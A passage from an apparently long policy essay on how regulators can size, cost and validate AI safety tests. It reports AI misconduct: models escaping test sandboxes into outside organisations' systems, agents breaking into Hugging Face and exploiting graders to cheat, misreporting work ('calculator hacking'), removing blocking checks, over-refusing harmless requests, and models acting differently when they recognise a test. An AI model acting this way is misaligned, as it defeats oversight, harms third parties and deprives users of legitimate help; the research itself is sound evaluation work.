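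The definition of failure also made a large difference. Most of Gemma's failures were answers that didn't explicitly refuse, and most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish. Gemma failed 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS when every kind of failure counted, 4.2 times as often when only harmful answers counted, and 11 times as often when unclear refusals counted but pure gibberish didn't.

Angell and colleagues provide better evidence for testing each request repeatedly. They sent five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of them when judged only on its single most likely answer to each. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. This matters if an attacker can keep trying, because a request that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 63% chance of drawing at least one in 100 attempts.

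If the claim is about what the model usually does, a few answers per request are enough. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found that one answer from Llama-3.1-8B matched the majority verdict of 20 answers for 92.5% of requests, and three answers matched it for 95%. After that, money is better spent on varying the wording and the grader than on more repeats. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) projects that using three wordings and three AI graders on a safety benchmark would halve the statistical error for nine times the cost. Five wordings and eight repeats would reduce it by only a further 5%, for 120 times the cost.

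### Writing a claim that a test can support

1. **Define a failure.** Name the harm, describe the answers that count and decide who or what will grade them.
2. **Describe the uses covered.** Give the version of the model, its safeguards, the languages and the kind of user. For attacks, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, also record how much access the attacker had and how many attempts.
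3. **Set the highest tolerable failure rate.** Work back from the expected use. Ten failures a day in a million uses is 1 in 100,000.
4. **Calculate the number of trials.** State what counts as one trial, divide 3 by the tolerable rate, and multiply by 1 + (m − 1)ρ if the requests are related. If the test will allow any failures, fix the number now and add trials to match.
5. **Change the claim if the test is too big.** A regulator who can't get 300,000 trials can accept a weaker bound, cover fewer uses or ask for a different kind of evidence. Running a smaller test and keeping the original claim is the one option to avoid.
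6. **Publish the failures and the trials, counted in the same unit.** Anthropic's report on Claude 2 gave four harmful results from 328 requests, but the model had answered each request five times. As Kaur points out, readers can't work out from this how often an answer was harmful.

A tester who could collect only 3,000 unrelated requests and saw no failures might write: "When users of the public version send a single message in English asking for help with fraud, the model gives usable help less than once in 1,000 messages. We are 95% confident of this because we saw no failures in 3,000 messages drawn at random from real requests of this kind, with one answer to each."

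## Counting what a test costs and who pays

The 3,000 answers behind that claim about fraud would cost about 25 cents at the prices Broadwater paid. Finding 3,000 unrelated real requests and judging whether each answer was usable would cost far more, and so would a test in which a model tries to break into a network or experts try to get dangerous help from it. A regulator adding up the burden has to count building the test, computing, experts' time, human participants, access to the model, delay and containment.

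### Estimating each part

Building a test mostly takes staff time, so the estimate is the number of people multiplied by the months they spend, plus materials. Materials can be expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious software flaws that nobody has published. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments for them.

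The building cost per model depends on how long the test stays useful. A test that costs $1.5 million to build costs $50,000 per model if it is used on 30 models. The cost rises to $300,000 per model if the test saturates after five, meaning that models score too high for it to tell them apart.

Even an existing test takes work to set up. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that one of the company's best engineers needed an uninterrupted week to set up BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias.

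The computing cost of a test is the number of tasks, times the tokens (word fragments) the model reads and writes per task, times the price per token. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on natural hazards and other earth science, used 161,600 tokens per task on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One pass through its roughly 405 tasks cost $3,272 at $50 per million tokens. The same pass cost $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash, which used more than twice as many tokens but is priced at $0.28 per million. These are list prices, and a developer that tests its own model pays only to run its own machines. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act as advocates for patients, estimates $770 for 141 runs of Claude Opus 5.

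Repeating a test multiplies its cost. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one project spent about $40,000 running nine models through nine agent benchmarks once, and that running everything eight times would cost about $320,000. Repeats matter because a single run can make an agent look more reliable than it is. On a customer-service benchmark, success fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs.

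Testers can shrink some question sets 100-fold or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but they can shrink agent benchmarks at most 3.5-fold. Neither reduction works for claims about rare failures, because those depend on the number of trials.

The cost of expert time is the number of days multiplied by a daily rate. Apollo Research is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months in total, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The daily rate understates the cost because evaluators are scarce, so testing one model leaves less time for others. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The developer's experts have to help too. When an outside group audited Anthropic's models for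 dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had to provide full-time assistance, which took people away from its own testing.

The cost of human participants starts with their number, hours and pay. A trial that pays 200 novices $25 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $200,000, before laboratory space or supervision.

If testing holds up a release, the developer loses whatever it would have earned in the extra days. But a 20-day test causes no delay if other preparations take a month anyway.

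Access is the hardest part of a test to price, because the developer is risking its secrets. Anthropic has given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but not to the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR used high-level access to study how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help rival developers. Deep access can therefore give the evaluator a more rigorous test, but readers still have to take much of the result on trust.

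### Published figures

| Kind of test | What the figure covers | Figure | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety question set | 225 requests, 50 answers each, one model | $0.95 | 2026, Broadwater |
| Simulated network attack | Median Zero Energy run, GPT-6 Astra | $429 | 2026, Help Net Security |
| Agent benchmark | 141 runs of Claude Opus 5 | about $770 | October 2026, *BABA-Bench* |
| Agent benchmark | One run of GAIA, a general test of AI assistants | $7.80 to $2,829 | April 2026, Hugging Face |
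| Repeating published AI research | One agent, 20 papers, including grading | about $9,500 | April 2026, Hugging Face |
| Expert investigation, including red-teaming | Apollo Research's team inside OpenAI | 6 people for 4 months | November 2026, Mowshowitz |
| Human participants | Experts attempting the same research tasks as AI agents | 71 attempts | April 2026, Hugging Face |

The dollar figures cover running and grading the tests, which is the easiest part to measure. The last two rows list only people, time or attempts, with no dollar figures. The 71 attempts set a human baseline for comparing models, which is different from testing whether a model helps novices do harm.

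A university group comparing many models may not be able to afford these amounts. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of a programming benchmark that includes images at over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models, and developing an agent can take dozens of passes. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance was falling, but the overall cost of benchmarking was still rising because people wanted better models, which are larger and reason for longer.

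A more expensive agent isn't necessarily a better one. On a test of web browsing, Hugging Face found that one agent cost $1,577 and succeeded 40% of the time, while another cost $171 and succeeded 42% of the time. The two used different models and supporting software. In a safety test, an expensive but badly equipped agent can make a dangerous model look harmless.

### Keeping a capable agent contained

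A test of hacking ability gives the model something to attack, so the tester has to make sure the model can't reach real systems. In 2026 these safeguards failed at several companies. Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and got into the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed this in July. Meta disclosed in August, and Google in September, that models had also reached real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. In a separate case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

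Containing a test requires a closed network and staff to check and monitor it. Tests may also have to stop while somebody fixes a fault, as when Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations for a time. A tally of the burden of containment should include these missed tests and the harm to any organisation that a model breaks into. A tally that covered only the developer, the tester and the regulator would miss that harm, because the organisation is none of these.

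Isolation can also make a test less valid. Real attackers can use the internet, so a model in a sealed network may seem weaker than it is. One frontier developer told Canal that he needn't buy unpublished flaws, because its model could find new ones by using the open internet as an "exploit finder". Giving the model that access would save a lot of money, but it would remove the barrier that protects everybody else.

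Evaluators also have to protect themselves from human attackers. In March 2026, thieves stole a key that gave METR access to public models. They used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. A developer had supplied the credits for free, so METR did not lose that money, but it had no way to cap the spending, and the theft was hard to distinguish from its normal heavy use. METR (2026) believes nobody reached sensitive information, and it has increased its spending on security. Even a small evaluator needs this protection if it handles unreleased models.

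### Too little time and too little access

In July 2026, some evaluators told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and their usage was capped. Building good cybersecurity benchmarks was also becoming too expensive. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, thought all of this followed from the voluntary system, because evaluators who depend on a company's permission "have to stay on their good side".

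A usage cap can prevent a thorough test even when the evaluator can afford one. Eight passes of EarthVerse on Claude Fable 5 would take about 524 million tokens. If the developer allows 100,000 tokens a minute and four evaluators share them equally, each gets 36 million a day and needs about 15 days for the eight passes. An evaluator with only five days would finish two passes. Raising the cap would use some of the developer's computing capacity, but it wouldn't delay the release.

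Some evaluators want to test models during training instead of right before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing, before it is released. Earlier testing would also reduce the rush before release. But evaluators would need access for months, and an early result might not hold for the finished model.

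### The same bill for a small and a large developer

Suppose a law requires the programme below for each new model. The computing figure is one model's share of Hugging Face's $320,000. The other costs are invented and assume that a month of one person's work costs $20,000.

| Part of the burden | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Nine agent benchmarks, eight runs each | $36,000 |
| Outside experts | Six people for four months | $480,000 |
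| Developer's staff helping them | Two people for four months | $160,000 |
| Human trial | Pay for 200 novices | $200,000 |
| Containment | Closed network and monitoring | $120,000 |
| Total | | $996,000 |

The total, about $1 million, is 20% of a year's revenue for a developer that takes in $5 million and 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion. Testing four new models a year raises those shares to 80% and 0.02%.

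Delay adds to the difference. If the small developer spends $5 million a year and has nothing else to sell, a month's wait costs it about another $400,000. The large developer may lose more money in total, but it can keep selling its previous model.

Computing makes up less than 4% of this bill, so cheaper computing would hardly help the small developer. Even if staff time cost half as much, staff and participants would still account for about three-quarters of the total.

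Much of this money now comes from the companies being tested or from the evaluators' own funds. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but uses access and tokens that developers provide, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

### Remedies and what they give up

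Exempting developers below a size or computing threshold saves them the entire $1 million and would fit Anthropic's proposal to test only the largest systems. But a small firm's model may be as capable as a large one's, and the exemption would leave it untested. If two of the ten dangerous models on a market come from exempt firms, a test with a 90% detection rate catches about seven of the ten instead of nine.

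A computing threshold would cover a small firm that trains a very large model, but it would miss one that gets similar abilities from less computing. EarthVerse suggests that ability can be only loosely related to cost. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 73.5 and Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0, although testing DeepSeek cost about one seventy-fourth as much. The benchmark doesn't measure danger or the computing used in training, so it can't show where a threshold should be. A threshold based on dangerous capability would fit the purpose better, but the regulator would need some kind of test to apply it.

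Public funding can pay for a small developer's test, so its model doesn't have to be exempted. The developer would still bear the delay and, in the example, $160,000 of its staff's time. Taxpayers would also pay to test very rich companies' products unless the government charged those companies a fee. The budget would limit the number of tests, and CAISSI's $10 million a year would pay for about ten of these programmes, with nothing left for its other work. Anthropic supports public funding, which would save it some money. For a small firm with a capable model, publicly funding the test is still better than waiving it. Exemptions make more sense for the many firms whose models couldn't plausibly cause serious harm.

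Shared tools reduce repeated work. Hugging Face describes a developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run overlapping tests on the same models. If each published its full records in a common format, the next could spend its money on new tests. The saving is real, though Hugging Face has an interest in the idea because it hosts a collection of such records.

However, a standard tool may fit a particular model badly. HELM, a set of tests that Stanford researchers ran on many companies' models, required no significant engineering work from Anthropic. But it didn't use the conversation format that Anthropic had trained Claude on, so its results were misleading. BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests from more than 450 contributors, was so slow and awkward to run that Anthropic dropped it, and some of its tests had bugs. These experiences date from 2023 or earlier,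 but a fault in a shared tool can still distort the results of every model tested with it.

If countries recognise one another's test results, a developer that sells in three of them pays for one testing programme instead of three. Anthropic suggested experimenting with such agreements. But a country that accepts another's results gives up the chance to catch what the first tester missed. Two independent tests that each miss 10% of dangerous models would together miss only 1%. Agencies that use similar methods will tend to miss the same models, so the loss from skipping the second test is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Developers would also have a reason to go to the most lenient tester. Countries could reduce that problem by accepting each other's measurements while deciding for themselves what counts as a pass, but they would still need to check that the measurements were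 sound.

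## Checking whether a cheap test is informative

A regulator that adopts a cheap test, or accepts another country's results, needs to know how much a pass should change its estimate of the danger. That depends on the share of safe models that pass and the share of dangerous models that pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous and the regulator can choose among three tests.

| | Test A | Test B | Test C |
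|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass, of 900 | 855 (95%) | 720 (80%) | 899 (99.9%) |
| Dangerous models that pass, of 100 | 90 (90%) | 5 (5%) | 90 (90%) |
| Chance that a model which passes is dangerous | 9.5% | 0.7% | 9.1% |
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 18% | 35% | 91% |

Passing Test A lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 9.5%, so a pass is almost no evidence of safety, although the developers of 945 models could advertise one. Passing Test B lowers the chance to 0.7%, but the test also flags 180 safe models. Passing Test C means little, but a model that it flags is almost certainly dangerous. Searches for dangerous behaviour are often informative in only this one direction.

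The odds that a model is dangerous after it passes a test equal the odds beforehand multiplied by a ratio, which is the share of dangerous models that pass divided by the share of safe models that pass. Test B's ratio is 1/16, so passing it changes odds of 1 to 9 to 1 to 144. Test A's ratio is 90% divided by 95%, which is close to 1, so passing it hardly changes the odds. The ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on the starting chance of danger, which is 10% in this example but unknown for real models. If half of all models were dangerous, passing Test B would lower the chance of danger from 50% to about 6%, and passing Test A would lower it to 49%.

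The checks below estimate a real test's two pass rates or look for reasons to distrust its results.

### Comparing it with a costlier test

The most direct check is to run both the cheap test and a thorough one that experts trust more on the same models. Suppose 40 models take both. The thorough test flags ten of them, and the cheap test flags six of those ten and three of the other 30. If the thorough test is right, the cheap one has a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so a pass lowers a model's chance of being dangerous from, say, 10% to 4.7%. But with only ten dangerous models in the sample, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which would put the chance of danger after a pass between 8.4% and 1.5%.

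The sample has to include models that passed the cheap test, or the comparison can't reveal false passes. Almost any quiz can separate a very weak model from a very strong one, so the sample should also include models near the danger threshold, which are the ones the regulator needs help judging.

In biology, the cheap test is a set of written questions. Leading models outperform experts on several of these benchmarks, which has raised fears that the models could help a novice make a virus. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a more expensive test with 153 people who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. For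 eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, the first of the core tasks, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but chance could explain that difference. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

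The trial was inconclusive, so it does not show that the written benchmarks raised a false alarm. Its interval runs from AI reducing success by a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. At the $25 an hour assumed in the earlier example, participants' pay alone would come to about $2.6 million.

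Even a larger trial of this design couldn't show whether a model with a higher benchmark score gives novices more help, because it would only compare one set of models with no AI. Testing that would require separate groups using weaker and stronger models. The models in the trial are also more than a year old.

Still, the trial suggests why a written benchmark might overstate the danger. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. People who used the AI more weren't more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A benchmark could partly correct for this by using questions that novices actually asked.

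The trial also shows how to get more information from an expensive reference test. Only nine people finished, but the researchers had recorded how far each person got, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Those steps aren't independent, because someone who gets stuck early misses all the later ones, but they still provide more information than the number of finishers alone.

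### Comparing it with real use

For common failures, the best reference for judging a test is how the model behaves after release. OpenAI tests new models on "challenging prompts", real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues checked whether these tests predicted behaviour in ChatGPT. They looked at 13 cases in which a type of banned answer became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in seven cases, about as many as random guessing would.

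The researchers also replayed ordinary conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction in 12 of the 13 cases. Thirteen is a small number, but the result suggests that a test made of deliberately difficult messages can be a poor guide to ordinary use, though it may still be the better guide to attacks.

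Replaying conversations can also produce poor forecasts. For GPT-5.4, the researchers' forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every failure would stay as common as before. Their worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2. The researchers work for OpenAI, but they fixed these forecasts before looking at the real rates and published their errors.

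Outside evaluators don't have a developer's private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their predictions of which of two models would do better were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance but not accurate enough to decide a close case. A regulator could also require the developer to record its forecast before release and report the measured rate afterwards.

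### Running it on models with known faults

Developers can also try the test on models whose faults they already know. They train some copies of a model to have a hidden fault, such as occasionally writing insecure code, and confirm that the fault is present. They mix these with ordinary copies and give them all to testers who don't know which is which. Developers can then estimate the detection rate from the results on the altered copies and the false-alarm rate from the results on the ordinary ones.

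If a test flags all 20 models with planted faults, its detection rate for faults of that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. If it flags 18, the rate is probably between 68% and 99%. Both calculations assume the 20 results are independent, so the developer needs many different faults, preferably planted by a team that didn't design the test.

Planted faults may also be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses related evidence, from what it calls "adversarially-designed training processes", to argue that the company's models have no undetected severe and pervasive misalignment. It rates such misalignment as only "somewhat unlikely" on that evidence alone, and as "very unlikely" when it also considers the company's experience with earlier models, an analysis of how the company trained these ones and a direct assessment of their behaviour.

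Past faults can be used in the same way as planted ones. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release. They call this limited evidence because it covers only one fault, which was fairly common.

The easiest version of this check is to run the test on obviously useless models, such as a program that refuses everything and one that answers at random. If either passes, so might a model that has learned nothing about safety. Anthropic needed such a control in 2023, when some of its models got a perfect score on the social-bias test BBQ. The models weren't answering the questions, which came to light after one of the test's developers asked whether they were.

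Harmless requests are a useful control for tests of refusal. *RefusalBench* compares how models respond to dangerous and harmless requests about biological research. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous requests, so a test containing only those would have rated them about equally. But their refusal rates for harmless requests ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi's refusals have the same defect as Test A, since they are almost as common for harmless requests as for dangerous ones.

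Newer tests have begun to include both harmful and harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that rewards models for refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. A model can't get a good score by refusing everything. But four of the index's five parts are public tests, so models may have seen the questions in training.

### Changing the wording and the length of the conversation

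A test whose result changes with trivial details isn't measuring danger. In 2023, Anthropic found that relabelling the answers from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could move accuracy on a popular knowledge test by about 5%. If a safety test is that sensitive and the pass mark is 90%, a model scoring 88% in one format might pass in another. Evaluators can check for this by writing several versions of each question before testing, running them all and reporting the spread. Many benchmark makers don't take even basic statistical precautions. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

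Some changes of wording should affect the result, and the regulator then has to decide which version matches real use. Anthropic's Siren test gives an AI agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed digital workspace, with something useful for the task outside it. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked outside the sandbox, or accessed or tried to access what was there, 21% to 32% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. That lower figure is a fair estimate for customers who write out their rules, but it would be far too low for those who don't.

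Many easy-to-run safety tests send one message and grade one reply. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) recommends testing whole conversations as well. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its warning that a model which handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic has another AI model play the user and react to each reply, and a single inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation.

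Anthropic bases these recommendations on its own experience, but there is also some comparative evidence. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 leading models and found that attacks succeeded 2% to 65% of the time when they used a single message and 8% to 88% of the time when they used several.

A regulator can't fix this by adding a standard margin to single-message scores, because the ranking of models may change too. Suppose Model X has a 2% chance of failing at each of five messages, while Model Y has a 1% chance at each of the first four and a 20% chance at the fifth. Y looks twice as safe in a single-message test, but it fails at least once in about 23% of full conversations, compared with about 10% for X. A tester can check whether the ranking changes by running a sample of models through both formats. The simulated user needs checking too,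 since it may stop sooner than a real person or behave in ways that no person would.

### Checking the grader

A cheap test usually relies on another AI model to grade the answers. Kumari reports that these graders can overlook harmful details and favour longer answers and models made by the same company. A grader might mark a harmful answer as safe because it includes a warning.

When failures are rare, small grading errors can hide differences between models. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader catches 80% of those but also flags 2% of harmless answers. The measured failure rate will be about 2.8%. For a model that is harmful half as often, it will be about 2.4%, which is only 14% lower.

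Experts can find the wrongly flagged answers by rereading everything the grader flagged. Finding the harmful answers it missed is harder, because only about one in 490 of the cleared answers in this example is harmful. An expert who rereads 100 of them will probably find none. It takes less work to give the grader some answers that experts already know to be harmful and count how many it catches.

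Human reviewers can also make mistakes when they rush. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) looked through work by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. At first the grader seemed to be mistaken, but a closer look showed that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed from those in its code. Ulurmak and Kurban also cite a METR report of models that exploited the scoring system or visible test answers instead of completing the task. Reviewers therefore have to check what the model did as well as its final answer.

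An accurate grader is little help if it counts the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a test that counts refusals, yet Anthropic regards refusing to engage with someone in crisis as a failure in itself. Anthropic recommends that subject experts help define a good answer. This takes more work than counting refusals, but the regulator only has to do it once per test.

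### When a model recognises the test

Models can distinguish most tests from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to identify the tests. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from six kinds of standard test and mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests. It seemed to recognise most of the tests from obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

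Recognising a test spoils it only if the model then behaves differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations. The test measured whether a model working on a long task respected the warnings it came across. All six models behaved worse in the test, although one might expect models to behave better when they recognise one. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

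The likely explanation is that the models misjudged what the test was for. Infobae reports that they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. They succeeded in 22.8% of attempts where they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, which would make ignoring the warning seem right. Hsu and Arnesen then found in an experiment that telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, whereas naming the right purpose substantially raised the success rate and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. They studied only six models and could match the tests to real situations only approximately.

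Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*. A regulator could therefore use such a test to compare models, but shouldn't treat the score as an estimate of how often a model respects warnings in practice.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. peralice gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a few days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But since a model may behave better or worse when it recognises a test, no fixed correction will work.

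The problem will probably grow. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies models' reasoning about how they are being graded or overseen. OpenAI reports that this reasoning became more common during parts of the training meant to improve the abilities of o3 and later models. A test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next, so testers have to repeat this check for each generation.

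The worst case is a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, work through what 1,000 clean tests would prove about a model that starts with a 50% chance of having harmful aims:

- If a harmful model misbehaves at random 1% of the time, passing all 1,000 tests lowers the chance to less than 1 in 20,000.
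- If a harmful model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, it always passes. The chance stays at 50%, however many tests there are.
- If a harmful model can't tell tests from real use, any misbehaviour risks exposure. Its best strategy in their simplest version is to misbehave about once in 1,000 uses, which gives it a 37% chance of passing. A pass then lowers the chance of harmful aims to about 27%, and a model that slips through causes about ten incidents in 10,000 uses.

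The paper stresses that these are simplified models. It also notes that even perfectly realistic tests can fail if real use contains signs that no test could include, because a model could wait for one before misbehaving.

A regulator can ask for three measurements before relying on a behavioural test: how often a separate model can tell that it is a test, how the results change when the instructions state its purpose, and how the results compare with those from replayed real conversations. Success on a test of ability is less vulnerable to the model recognising the test. A model can hide an ability, but if it breaks into a test network under fair conditions, it has the ability to do so.

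### The gravest risks have no reference test

Nobody can release a model to find out whether it helps someone start an epidemic. For the harms that matter most, there is therefore no reference result to check a cheap test against, and its true detection rate will remain unknown. Partial checks can still limit what anyone is entitled to claim.

A poor result on easy cases can be enough to reject a test. Suppose a test flags only 60% of planted faults, and we have good reason to think real faults are harder to find. If 95% of safe models pass, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 4.5% at best. A regulator who needs that chance to be below 1% can reject the test without seeing a real catastrophe. A good result on planted faults is weaker evidence, because the test may still miss real ones.

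Testers can also study a harmless version of a step that a dangerous project would require. Hong and colleagues had participants make a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the core tasks, so the true success rate could be as high as about 11.5%, at 95% confidence. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so someone with the same skills who wanted to do harm should have a lower chance of success. But participants had eight weeks and used models from mid-2025, so a more determined person with a newer model might do much better.

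Milder failures of the same kind also provide some evidence. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for ways its models might misbehave, and reports that these agents have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. It turns such findings into fixed tests. A regulator could use the same cases to see whether a cheap test catches faults that its designers didn't plant. A test that misses these faults is unlikely to catch a model that does the same things more carefully and for worse purposes.

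If none of these checks gives a usable detection rate, the regulator can still use the test to flag models for closer examination, but not to clear them.

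## Choosing among tests and using cheap ones to screen for expensive ones

A regulator usually chooses among several imperfect tests, including cheap ones that can only flag models and thorough ones that few can afford. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) sets out a method for deciding which tests a regulator may fairly require. The article appeared in *Science* in February and grew out of workshops that the EU's AI Office convened. Its two lead authors work for the AI Office, which would apply the method, though they write in a personal capacity.

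### Suitable, necessary and balanced

EU law requires a regulator's measures to be proportionate to their aims, meaning suitable, necessary and balanced. Mougan and colleagues apply these three conditions to tests.

A suitable test provides at least a minimum amount of information about the risk in question. The article names four qualities to look for:

- Realistic: the test reflects real conditions, such as incomplete information and the people involved.
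- Sensitive: scores change when the model's ability changes. A test that every model aces, or that none can start, fails here.
- Specific: the tasks belong to a particular route to harm, such as a step in a cyberattack.
- Rigorous: the test follows measurement science, so that it is valid and gives consistent results.

These are all matters of degree, and the article leaves the regulator and scientists to decide how much of each is enough in a given case.

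A test is necessary if no other test is at least as effective and less burdensome.

A test is balanced if its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit. Whether it does depends on the latest estimate of the model's danger, the regulator's confidence in that estimate, the developer's size, and whether the developer caused its own difficulties. For example, a company that hands over its model three days before release has little reason to complain that a 20-day test delays it. Taking the developer's size into account is harder to defend, for the same reason that exempting small developers is.

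### Burden against effectiveness

Mougan and colleagues plot each way of running a test as a point on a chart of burden against effectiveness. The frontier joins the points that no other point beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Suppose a regulator wants to detect at least half of dangerous models and has five tests with equal false-alarm rates.

| Test | Burden per model | Detection rate | On the frontier? |
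|---|---|---|---|
| P | $20,000 | 50% | Yes |
| Q | $60,000 | 40% | No: P costs less and detects more |
| R | $300,000 | 80% | Yes |
| S | $900,000 | 80% | No: R detects as many for less |
| T | $2 million | 100% | Yes |

Test Q is unsuitable because it detects too few dangerous models, and Test S is unnecessary because R does the same job for a third of the price. To choose among P, R and T, the regulator has to decide how much more detection is worth paying for. If five in 100 models are dangerous, replacing P with R costs another $28 million per 100 models and catches 1.5 more dangerous ones, or about $19 million for each extra one caught. Replacing R with T costs another $170 million and catches one more. A regulator who expects a dangerous model to do $100 million of harm should therefore choose R.

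### Three tests of hacking ability

The article applies its method to an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. It compares three existing tests.

In *HonestCyberEval* (2024), Ristea and Mavroudis tested models on flaws that a security competition had planted in a copy of Nginx, a popular web server. They gave each model the files containing the flaw and up to 15 attempts to write an input that would trigger it. Mavroudis also co-wrote the *Science* article.

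*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find, exploit or patch real flaws that organisations paid outsiders to report. Testers can make a flaw easier to find by giving hints, ranging from its general type to the full report.

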